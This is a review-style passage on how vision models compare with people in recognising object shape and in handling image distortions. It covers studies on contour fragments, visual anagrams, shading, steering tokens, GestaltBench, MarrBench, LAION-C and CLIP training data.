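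Much of this reversal seems to come from the new alterations rather than from the matching. Even at one pair of settings that the researchers had not matched for damage, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, and ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blur and 72% after distortion. Blur weakens fine contours more than the bilateral filter does, and smooth bending leaves neighbouring parts next to each other. The damage scale may also count harmless departures from particular pictures as damage, because the researchers fitted it to the same 800 clean photographs they then altered, using up to 512 numbers per photograph. Suppression tests cannot establish whether CNNs rely more on shape or on texture while the answer depends on the choice of alteration.

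### Answer options and category names

Ordinary accuracy scores are also sensitive to the format of a test. Kul and Wills tested people and the vision-language model CoCa on the same set of ObjectNet photographs, but changed the permitted answers:

| Answers allowed | Viewing time for people | People | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine categories for both | 50 milliseconds | 86% | 92% |
| Any word for people, 1,000 labels for CoCa | 50 milliseconds | 71% | 70% |
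| Any word for people, 1,000 labels for CoCa | Unlimited | 94% | 70% |

Depending on the row, CoCa is better than people, about equal to them or far behind. The last row is the least equal comparison, because people had unlimited time and CoCa had to rule out hundreds of irrelevant labels. It also favours people because the researchers had kept only photographs that all eight volunteers in an earlier naming study called by the same name.

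Kul and Wills also criticise claims of human-level accuracy that rest on top-five scoring, which counts a network as correct if the right name is among its five best guesses. People usually get one guess. Firestone suggests asking people for ranked lists as well. Shown a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, a person would say "teapot" and many CNNs say "golf ball", but the person might well list "golf ball" second.

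An experiment's categories can also differ from ImageNet's. ImageNet has no "helmet", only "crash helmet" and "football helmet", so Kul and Wills gave most of their networks eleven outputs for ten categories. Average accuracy also depends on which categories the experimenter includes. In their first experiment, Kul and Wills deliberately mixed categories that were easy, moderate and hard for CNNs, without considering how hard they were for people. Even with a final layer retrained for those categories, the CNNs were still much less accurate than people on plates, vases and baskets. The researchers suggest that plates are difficult because their outline changes so much as they tilt.

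## Whether models can use an object's global shape

A network may misname an object with a clear outline because it never computed how the parts are arranged, or because it computed the arrangement but gave it too little weight in choosing a name. If the arrangement is only underweighted, a small correction to the weighting is enough. Otherwise the network needs new features, from a different design or different training images.

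Researchers can test whether a network already represents global shape by freezing it and retraining only its final layer, or by fitting a linear decoder to its activity. If the network does represent global shape, its accuracy should then come close to that of people, and a vision-language model should improve when the question tells it to go by shape. Otherwise, these changes will not help much. Only retraining the earlier layers could help, and even that would fail if the network's design rules out global shape.

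The decoder results for AlexNet suggested neglect of global shape, but a decoder could have succeeded by using short pieces of outline, which are also enough for a network to classify a scrambled silhouette. A stricter test needs images in which no small region is enough to identify the object.

### Outlines broken into fragments

In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Ben Lonnqvist and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, made such pictures by erasing most of an object's contours. They began with photographs of objects in twelve everyday categories, including bananas and shovels (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*). A program extracted the contours and replaced them with small separate marks. In one version the marks were spots with no direction, and in the other they were short line segments that followed the contour. Each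 version had nine levels, from as many marks as would fit without overlapping down to 12% of that number.

Fifty people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a mask, and chose one of the twelve categories for each picture. Half saw the spots and half saw the segments. Everyone started with the sparsest pictures and worked up to the complete contours and the colour photographs, on which people made almost no mistakes. Most models also did very well on those.

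The researchers tested 1,038 models, about half of which they had trained themselves. Models with ImageNet labels could take the test zero-shot. For the other test, the researchers fitted a linear decoder to each model's second-to-last layer, separately for each level, using 120 new fragmented pictures. They then fitted a line to the accuracy of people and of the models that others had trained. In this table, x is the percentage of marks in the picture and ln is the natural logarithm:

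| Observer | Accuracy | 12% of marks | 35% of marks | 100% of marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 ln x − 0.51 | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| Models with a fitted decoder | 0.09 ln x + 0.03 | 25% | 35% | 44% |
| Zero-shot models | 0.04 ln x − 0.03 | 7% | 11% | 15% |

The slope, the number in front of the logarithm, determines how much an observer gains each time the number of marks doubles. The gain is about 20 percentage points for people, 6 for models with a decoder and 3 for zero-shot models. People and models with a decoder do about equally badly with very few marks, but people improve much faster as the outline fills in.

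Guessing would give 8%, so the average zero-shot model hardly recognised anything. The decoders roughly tripled the average zero-shot accuracy, so many models held useful information that their final layers did not turn into the right name. But even with all the marks present, the decoders reached only about half the human score. Part of the remaining gap may come from the decoders, because ten examples per category are few for training a classifier that has to weigh hundreds or thousands of numbers.

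Accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-4o, tested zero-shot, came close to human accuracy. Across all 1,038 models, decoder accuracy correlated at 0.81 with the number of training images, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation, and at 0.33 with the amount of computation per image. When the researchers analyzed these factors together with architecture type, architecture mattered much less on average than either. Only models trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy.

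The correlation of 0.81 probably overstates how much a good modern network would gain from more images. Most of the models that the researchers trained themselves were small or had few training images, in some cases only a few hundred, and a network trained on so few images is bad at recognising anything. Models trained on the largest image collections also tend to be larger and to be trained on text as well.

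Lonnqvist's team asked whether the successful models were joining the marks into outlines. People did better with segments than with spots, presumably because a segment indicates where the contour goes next. Models also did better with segments. Their advantage was smaller than people's, but it was larger in models trained on more images (a correlation of 0.59). Among 50 models chosen to cover the range of scores, those with a larger advantage were also more robust to noise, blur and similar damage to ordinary photographs. These results suggest that the models join the marks, but a segment, unlike a spot, also shows the slope of the contour at that point, and a decoder could use the slopes without joining the marks.

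When the researchers trained ResNet-18, a small CNN, on ImageNet together with fragmented versions of its pictures, it became better at recognising fragmented objects but slightly less accurate on colour photographs. Its shape bias also rose above that of the ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs. Doshi (2025) likewise reports that ordinary feedforward CNNs lack human-like contour integration but can acquire it through fine-tuning. Neuroscientists have usually attributed this ability to sideways connections between neurons in the first visual area of the cortex. Feedforward CNNs have no such connections, so these results are evidence against the idea that their design prevents contour integration.

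### Silhouettes and repeated objects

A study published in *iScience* in September 2026 reported less favourable results. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They altered the pictures to separate three sources of information. Black silhouettes kept only the outline. Patches of texture, such as fur, had no recognisable outline. Other pictures were filled with many small copies of objects, which preserved the objects' internal detail but destroyed the usual silhouette.

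The networks were consistently worse than people at recognizing objects from silhouettes alone, and none reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. He et al. concluded that people prioritize overall form, while networks depend mainly on local detail and texture.

This is consistent with the results with fragments. Most of Lonnqvist and colleagues' models also fell far short of people, and the clearest exception was GPT-4o, a general chat model. Südostschweiz describes Kato's networks as very varied in design and training but does not list them, so they may not have included a similar model. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle*, apparently about the same study, reports that AI sometimes mistook altered pictures for crossword puzzles. "Crossword puzzle" is an ImageNet label, so at least some of the networks were probably ordinary ImageNet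 classifiers. Reproducing the whole human pattern is also a stricter requirement than matching human accuracy on one task.

A low score on silhouettes does not settle whether a network can use an object's global shape. The network may not represent the shape, or its final layer, trained on photographs, may be unable to classify a shape without surface detail.

### The same patches in two arrangements

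In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pictures that differ only in how their sixteen square patches are arranged. In one order, for example, the patches form a wolf, and in another they form an elephant.

The researchers made these pairs with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, the generator computed one correction to make the picture look more like the first object and another to make the rearranged picture look more like the second, then combined the two. Both finished pictures contain exactly the same patches, so a model cannot distinguish them using only a list of their local features.

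A model scores only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed once in 81 attempts. Three of the 86 models show how much the scores vary:

| Model | Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Pairs named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | No labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Matching images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

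Nine categories give 72 ordered pairs, and these percentages correspond to 17, 44 and 56 of them. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 17 and 56 is much too large to be due to chance. The best models came close to human scores.

This changes the conclusion of the 2024 study by Doshi and colleagues, in which every model had a low or modest score for sensitivity to arrangement. That study included only seven vision transformers, and no SigLIP or DINOv2 models. Unlike the anagram test, its index also penalised sensitivity to rotation.

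The other main finding from 2024 has held up. Training on repainted photographs, adversarial training and sparsity all raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the anagram scores. The two measures correlated at 0.64 across all the models, so shape bias only moderately predicts sensitivity to arrangement.

BagNets scored close to chance, even though the small squares they process extend across the seams where patches meet. This suggests that the successful models were not just checking the seams. Restricting each patch in a middle layer of DINOv2 to exchanging information with patches one or two steps away sharply reduced the model's anagram score. Blocking those nearby exchanges and leaving the distant ones hardly changed it. *When Models See Wholes* also reports that the high-scoring models preserve information about each patch's position into their deeper layers.

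Some networks do use global shape, and they learned to do so without special training images. It is less clear why, because SigLIP differs from the ordinary ViT both in the amount of training data and in learning from text. The anagrams also don't show whether the ordinary ViT lacks information about arrangement or has it but doesn't use it, since the scores depend on the model's existing final layer.

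### Shading and a new final layer

Nicholas Baker, whose 2018 study introduced the scrambled silhouettes, has since worked with a group that retrained only a network's final layer. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Cutler, Baumel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness of the earlier pictures. Filling a silhouette with another object's texture removes the shading that shows how a surface curves and the shadows that one part of the object casts on another. Networks might seem not to use shape partly because the pictures contain so little of it.

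The researchers took 100 3D models of objects in ten categories, including elephants, fish, mugs and phones. They rendered each from twelve directions and covered every view with 100 textures, which gave 120,000 pictures with shading and another 120,000 showing only a textured silhouette. They tested five networks: three ResNet-50s (one trained on ImageNet alone, one also on repainted photographs and one on blurred ones), a ViT trained on 300 million images, and Swin, a transformer in which patches exchange information only within small windows.

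On average, the networks named the shape in 35% of the outline-only pictures and 46% of the shaded ones, while texture answers fell from 27% to 19%. Every network gave more shape answers than texture answers on the shaded pictures, and all but Swin did so on the outline-only ones. The earlier cue-conflict images, which lacked clean shading and had textured backgrounds, therefore made texture look more dominant than it is here.

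People named 87% of the outlines and 92% of the shaded objects. They had unlimited time and knew to go by shape, whereas the networks received no instruction. But these differences can't explain the whole gap. Even if every texture answer had been a shape answer, the networks would have named only about 62% of the outlines, because the rest of their answers matched neither shape nor texture.

The researchers then fine-tuned the ViT to name the shape, using only shaded pictures. In one version they retrained all its weights. In another they changed only the connections to its final layer, so the network had to make do with the features it already computed:

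| Observer | Shaded objects | Outlines only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 87% |
| ViT with a new final layer | 98% | 83% |
| ViT with all weights retrained | over 97% | over 97% |

Before fine-tuning, the ViT named 62% of the shaded objects by shape. Training only a new final layer raised this to 98%, so the ViT already represented nearly all the information it needed but gave it too little weight. With the new layer, the ViT did almost as well as people on outlines, even though the layer had never been trained on them. Retraining the earlier layers raised the score on outlines by about another 14 points.

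This is the most direct evidence for neglect, but the test was easy in some respects. The same 100 objects appeared in training and testing, usually in the same views with different textures, so the network could have learned about 1,200 particular forms instead of what elephants or mugs have in common. Many of the objects also have a distinctive part, such as a trunk or a handle, which may be enough to identify them without knowing how the rest is arranged.

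Shading seems to work differently in people and networks. When an object faced them or stood in profile, people were 95% accurate with or without shading, but when it faced away, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The five networks gained 12 points from shading in the familiar views and 8 when the object faced away. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's form in depth, while networks treat it as just another surface pattern.

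### Asking a model to go by shape

Vision-language models are simpler to test because researchers can tell them which cue to use. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that asking for the shape or the texture in a cue-conflict image changed the answers without much effect on accuracy. The models favoured shape by default, answering a neutral question much as they answered a request for shape, but they could also use some texture information. The researchers then used a program to search for better prompts for two models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and InternVL-Chat 1.1. The new prompts produced more texture answers than the handwritten ones, but about the same number of shape answers.

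Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, studied where such instructions stop working. One of their tests used hybrid images, which combine the coarse light and dark areas of one object with the fine detail of another. The coarse part resembles a very blurred photograph, in which little but the overall form remains. People named the coarse object 79.5% of the time. Here are the results for four models, first with a neutral question and then with one that asked for the coarse object:

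| Model | Neutral question | Request for the coarse object |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42% | 57% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44% | 57% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 63% |

The instruction helped, but none of the models reached the level of people who had received no instruction. Adding five worked examples to the prompt made almost no difference in the models tested this way. By contrast, when a word was printed across a picture of something else, asking the models to go by the word raised the share of answers that matched it to over 98% in all four models. The models could evidently follow this kind of instruction when the cue was easy to use.

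To find the obstacle, the researchers fitted linear decoders to the lists of numbers that the vision network passes to the language model. Several of the cues that prompting had failed to make the model use were hard to decode from those lists. Little information about these cues reaches the language model, and rewording the prompt cannot make up for that.

They then kept the vision network's weights fixed and trained only a few extra lists of numbers, called steering tokens, which they added to the lists for the image patches. With these tokens, the models' answers matched the requested cue 87–99% of the time, both in the hybrid images and in a similar test with foreground and background objects. Prompts had reached at most 68% on the same models. The training pictures showed different categories from the test pictures, so the tokens could not have worked by memorising particular objects.

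The vision network can therefore extract an object's coarse form with its existing weights, but it does not normally pass this on in a form that the language model can easily use. Coarse form is also only part of what people know about shape. Two objects can look similar when blurred and still differ in how their parts fit together.

### Figures that a description can miss

General chat models still fail many tests of overall form. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 3,613 pictures, most of which contain a word, an animal or some other target that a viewer has to assemble from scattered or disguised pieces. On a set of 60 pictures, with the same questions and scoring for people and models, two people found 67% of the targets, Qwen3.7-Plus found 30%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28% and GPT-5.5 18%.

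These totals mix very different abilities. Some of the pictures contain Chinese idioms fused into a single character, mirror writing or abstract portraits of particular people, and a model could fail on any of these for reasons unrelated to the shape of objects. The three tasks with animals are more relevant here. The table gives results from the full collection for the best of eleven models on each task, and for seven people who saw a small sample:

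| How the animal appears | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse black and white contours | 71% | 88% (GLM-5V-Turbo) |
| A grid of typed symbols | 69% | 47% (GPT-4o) |
| Hidden in the layout of a larger scene | 80% | 5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The contours are the pictures most like sketches, and the best model did better on them than people did. All eleven models named more than half of the animals. These results are less impressive because the researchers made the set easier by discarding the pictures that people could not recognise, which left 306 of 800. The human score is also uncertain, since each person saw only five pictures of each kind.

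The hidden animals resemble the scenes on which a network trained on the developmental visual diet did better than chat models. The models described the style of the scene correctly more than 90% of the time, so they had no general difficulty with the pictures. In the main test, the researchers asked them to describe the image in detail and named only the kind of target to look for, such as an animal. A model that described a forest but missed the zebra formed by the trees received no credit. More specific questions helped with some tasks but left large gaps on the hardest ones. Some failures therefore come from what the model focuses on in its description, while others persist even when it is told more specifically what to look for.

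Newer releases were not reliably better. On the animals made of symbols, GPT-4o scored 47%, GPT-5.1 45% and GPT-5.5 only 1%. It seems unlikely that GPT-5.5 lost nearly all ability to recognise shape, especially as it still named 73% of the animals drawn in contours. It may have focused on the symbols as text, or described them without naming the animal. Either would be a change in how the model uses the picture, but the scores alone cannot rule out a change in how it processes the picture.

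### Naming an object and tracing its form

A correct name does not show how accurately a model has located an object's edges. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in newer models by having them draw. The model can look at a picture, enlarge parts of it and lay a grid over it, but it has to write a program that draws the answer, such as the boundaries of all the objects. The researchers run the program on a computer that has no copy of the picture, so the program can't find the edges itself and can only draw what the model has worked out from looking.

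Each of the 54 tasks has several scores. Some measure coarse success, such as identifying the right content, and others measure whether the exact pixels are right. Within the same tasks, all ten models did better on the coarse scores, by 14 to 36 points out of 100. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall score (65.2), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol (60.2 each). For these three, the coarse scores averaged 72–85% and the pixel scores 60–67%.

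In a microscope image of eleven glands, the three leading models traced all eleven, while Qwen3.8-Max drew twelve straight strips. The strips were the wrong shape, but someone who checked only the count would have thought the result was nearly correct.

The leading models can evidently recover a good deal of form from a picture, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they detect only fragments of texture. They did much worse on real images than on computer-generated ones, though the tasks also differed. Gemini 4 Argon scored 40.8 on real images and 73.8 on generated ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 25.4 and 72.4.

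Poor tracing is weaker evidence that a model can't use shape. A model may trace poorly because of its perception, its memory for positions or the program it writes, and Tang and colleagues could not separate these causes. Good tracing doesn't prove that a model uses global shape either, because the model can follow a boundary piece by piece through enlarged views. The differences between the leading three models are also unreliable, because most tasks had only one test picture and each model attempted each task once.

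### An experiment that would separate the possibilities

The visual anagrams and the retrained final layer each supply what the other lacks. The anagrams require information about arrangement, but the published scores come from unchanged networks. The retraining experiment changed the network in the right way, but its pictures could often be named from a single part. A decisive experiment would apply the same series of changes to networks tested on anagrams:

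| Smallest change that brings accuracy to human level | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| A new final layer or, in a chat model, a prompt | The network represents arrangement but neglects it |
| A decoder on a middle layer, or steering tokens | The network can compute arrangement but loses it before the answer |
| Retraining all the weights | The design allows it, but the original training did not produce it |
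| None of these | The design may prevent it, or the training was insufficient |

The training and test pictures would need to show different individual objects, so that the network could not succeed by memorising outlines. People would need to name the same pictures after a brief glimpse. BagNets, which process only small squares of an image, should also go through every stage, because any improvement in them would mean the researchers had missed a local clue.

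The ordinary ViT-B/16, which named 17 of the 72 pairs, would be a good place to start. Its architecture is unlikely to be the obstacle, since SigLIP's version named 56.

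## Whether more data brings robustness to new distortions

Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images recognise objects in altered pictures far more accurately than networks trained on ImageNet. A large training set may teach a model to recognise objects in kinds of picture it was not trained on, or it may contain so many grainy, blurred and hand-drawn images that the test pictures are no longer new to the model. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by inventing distortions that are very rare on the web, and by retraining models after removing images similar to the test pictures from the training set.

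### Learning one distortion at a time

Before web-scale training, a 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three ImageNet-trained CNNs on twelve ways of altering a photograph, over 82,880 trials. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and false-colour pictures. People did slightly better than the networks when contrast was low, and much better when pictures were noisy, blurred or rotated. As the pictures got worse, the networks increasingly gave the same few answers. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 called almost everything a bottle, while people still used all sixteen answer categories about equally.

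Training a ResNet-50 on one distortion rarely helped it with others, even when both were kinds of noise. Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. The researchers trained two networks on eight kinds of picture each, with only uniform noise left out for the first and only salt-and-pepper noise left out for the second. Each network did well on all eight kinds but correctly named only 11–14% of the pictures with the noise it had not been trained on. Guessing would give 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

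People had never seen many of these distortions either, so it is possible to handle them without practice. Eight kinds of image may be too few for a model to learn this, but web images vary far more.

### Why ImageNet-C scores rose

For several years the standard test of robustness to distortion was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by running ImageNet test photographs through a program. It has 15 corruptions: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects such as fog and frost, and four digital effects such as heavy compression. Each comes in five strengths. A network's score on one corruption is

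CE = 100 × Σ E_s / Σ A_s

where E_s is the network's error rate at strength s, A_s is AlexNet's, and both sums run over the five strengths. A network that makes half as many errors as AlexNet scores 50. The overall result is the average over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better.

ResNet-50 scored 76.7 for errors on corrupted photographs, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. On clean photographs, ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%, which would give ResNet-50 a score of 55 on the same scale. Much of the progress on clean photographs had therefore not carried over to corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet when they counted only the extra errors that corruption caused.

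Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions in their ImageNet-C benchmark, but allowed other alterations of the training images. Scores then improved a great deal, and Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) investigated why in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. One common training method overlays several shifted copies of a photograph. The result looks similar to motion blur, and networks trained this way were much better at classifying motion-blurred pictures. Changing the colours of the training images did not have this benefit.

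To measure resemblance, they represented each alteration by the average change it makes to a trained network's internal list of numbers. The distance between a training method and a corruption is then

d = min ‖f(a) − f(c)‖

where f(c) is the average change that the corruption makes, f(a) is the change that one training alteration makes, and the minimum is over a large sample of training alterations. The distance is small if even one of them closely resembles the corruption. Mintun and his co-authors trained networks on small photographs with 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance went with fewer errors (a rank correlation above 0.6). They also made new corruptions that looked unlike those in ImageNet-C. Training methods designed for robustness did markedly worse on these, though some still beat ordinary training.

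A further experiment is more relevant to models trained on web images. The researchers trained networks on a mix of pictures with motion blur and pictures with impulse noise, which scatters brightly coloured pixels. Errors on noisy pictures stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained that noise. If a network can learn a distortion from rare examples, a small share of noisy or blurred images in a web collection is enough to make the distortions in ImageNet-C familiar to the model.

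In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and found pictures resembling all four groups of ImageNet-C corruptions. A good ImageNet-C score from a model trained on such a collection is therefore weak evidence that the model can handle a new distortion.

### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, replaces the familiar corruptions with six artificial ones:

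- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the picture with other photographs of a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts random regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and similar figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs.
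- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares of a grid lighter and darker.

The researchers applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 categories, including snakes, fruit and musical instruments, which gave 131,040 images. They tested 58 models.

Nineteen students provided the human scores, each completing 600 trials, for a total of 11,400. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the earlier experiments, then had two seconds to click on a category. They also earned a bonus for high scores.

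A low score would mean little if the distortions had destroyed the information needed to name the object. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned ViT-H, a large vision transformer originally trained on two billion web images, on more than 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" is the highest score among the 18 models whose results the researchers list in full:

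| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-H | ViT-H after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |

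Fine-tuning raised accuracy on mosaics from 45% to 81% and on vertical lines from 51% to 94%, so the pictures contain enough information for much higher scores than people or models without fine-tuning achieved. The gains also suggest that ViT-H had not already learned from the web how to recognize objects in such pictures, although its score on the checkerboard had little room to rise.

The best models beat the best person by 18 points on stickers, 35 on the checkerboard and 41 on geometric shapes. They did about equally well on the other three distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest version of vertical lines. In 2018, people did better on nearly every distortion. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet alone, averaged only 19.9% across the six distortions.

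### How far the comparison can be trusted

Taking the best model for each distortion favours the models, because the scores in that column come from three different ones. But the main result does not depend on this. EVA02-L, a vision transformer, averaged 66.8% across the six distortions. It beat the average person on all six and the best person on four. The best person beat it on mosaics and, by half a point, on glitched pictures.

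The column for the best person also shows only the top score for each distortion. Each student saw only two distortions, so about six people saw each one, and the best person on mosaics may not be the best on stickers. With 300 pictures per person and distortion, chance alone could shift a score by up to about six points, so the human lead of 4.4 points on mosaics is not reliable.

The sizes of the larger gaps depend partly on how strong the researchers made each distortion. They adjusted the strongest level until either people or a ViT-B did no better than guessing. This widens the models' lead if only people are reduced to guessing and narrows it if only the ViT-B is. Li and colleagues had also looked for distortions that were hard for models, which makes the models' success more impressive.

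LAION-C tests new distortions on very familiar kinds of photograph. The photographs came from ImageNet's test images, and the vision models in the table had all trained on ImageNet's training photographs. Without distortion, ViT-H named 99.8% of them correctly. A model might do worse on distorted photographs if the object, its pose and its setting were also unusual.

Backgrounds may explain part of the lead on images covered with stickers. At the strongest level, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify it from the background that remains visible. They did not test this separately. Cutting the objects out and placing them on plain backgrounds before adding the stickers would show how much the background contributes.

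Another possible explanation is how some of the models were trained. The two EVA models, which had the highest overall scores, learned by predicting hidden patches of images. Li and colleagues suggest that this prepared them for partly covered objects. If so, this is another case of training that resembles the test, even if the models never saw a picture covered in stickers. But BEiT-v2-L, which also trained on hidden patches, scored 43.8% on stickers and only 11.8% on geometric shapes, so this training does not prepare a model for every kind of covering.

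The EVA results also count against the idea that the number of training images is decisive. The two EVA models scored about ten points higher overall than ViT-H, although they trained on about 30 million and 38 million images and ViT-H trained on two billion. The comparison is confounded, however, because EVA models learn to reproduce what a CLIP-style network computes for hidden image patches, and so benefit indirectly from that network's much larger training set.

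General chat models scored lower than the best vision models. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person (47.0%) and below the best (55.2%). When GPT-4o made mistakes on stickers, it typically named something shown on them. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what chat models could do by late 2026.

*Back to Source* (2026) applied the distortions to further image collections to test methods that adapt a model while it is in use. Adapting to a distortion is a different ability from handling it on first encounter. Two other corruption tests from 2026, Bench-C and VLM-RobustBench, track how individual answers change when an image is damaged.

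A model's response to artificial distortions can help predict which photographs it will get wrong under real ones. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet photographs that had been shown on a screen or printed, then photographed again. For each of 44 models, they ranked the photographs by how much probability the right category kept under artificial corruption. The worst-ranked fifth contained, on average, 67% of the model's failures on mild screen pictures and 45% of those on mild prints, compared with 58% and 36% when they ranked by the model's confidence on the original photographs. More than half of the failures on prints therefore lay outside the worst-ranked fifth under either ranking.

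### Drawings and paintings

LAION-C cannot show how much of a model's performance comes from having seen similar images in training, because Li and colleagues mostly tested pretrained models. Other researchers have trained models on controlled sets of images, but mainly to study changes of style rather than distortions. Adding noise to a photograph leaves part of the original surface in place, whereas an artist replaces it with lines or paint. The 2021 comparison of 52 models found that people kept their advantage over models for longer on these artistic images than on distorted photographs.

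CLIP did much better on drawings than earlier models, and it differed from them in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested whether its robustness came from language or from the images. They used a measure called effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on the changed images − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

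Here β is the accuracy that a typical ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet score would have on the changed images. A model that does better on drawings only because it is more accurate overall therefore doesn't get a higher robustness score.

The researchers recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on these photographs with their captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same photographs with category labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Both were weak. The best version trained on captions correctly classified only 31.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so this experiment alone could have missed a benefit that appears in stronger models.

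A larger experiment used about 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr. One model learned from the images alone and then from 1.7 million category labels, which a program had assigned by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on changed images. CLIP training on the full captions gave 37.9% and 19.9%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the images, not the language, makes the model robust, although captions make it easy to assemble a varied collection. They also cite evidence that training on a random part of a collection lowers accuracy without lowering effective robustness. If so, more images of the same kinds would make a model more accurate overall without making it unusually robust. Their tests covered drawings, artworks, odd viewpoints and newly collected photographs, but not artificial noise or blur.

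The useful variety might consist simply of images that resemble the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked this with about 200 million images from LAION-400M, to which they added ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, using the lists of numbers that a CLIP model computes. They then removed every web image that was more similar to the test picture than that, and trained CLIP from scratch. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black and white drawings, and ImageNet-R of paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions:

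| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Those like ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Those like ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Those like any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would correctly name about 14% of the sketches. CLIP's lead over such a network fell from 36 percentage points to 31, so close matches in the training set explain only a small part of the lead.

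But removing the closest matches to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats and chairs, from which a model can learn what drawings look like in general. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier pruning were drawings, paintings or other renditions. This time they tried to remove all of them. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, counting an image as natural if it kept fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They used most of these labels to train programs that sorted the remaining images into 57 million natural images, nearly all of them photographs, and 16 million renditions.

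They trained the same version of CLIP on different mixtures, always with 57 million images in total, and tested it on image sets from which they had removed pictures of the wrong type:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

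When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell by more than half, but its accuracy on photographs did not fall. The random web images also include collages and other mixed pictures, which could have caused the difference, but the last row shows that replacing photographs with renditions was enough to restore accuracy on renditions.

Adding more photographs did not narrow the gap either. On most rendition tests, with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on photographs consistently had about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random web images. The 2024 study argues that the same would hold for larger collections, but did not test any.

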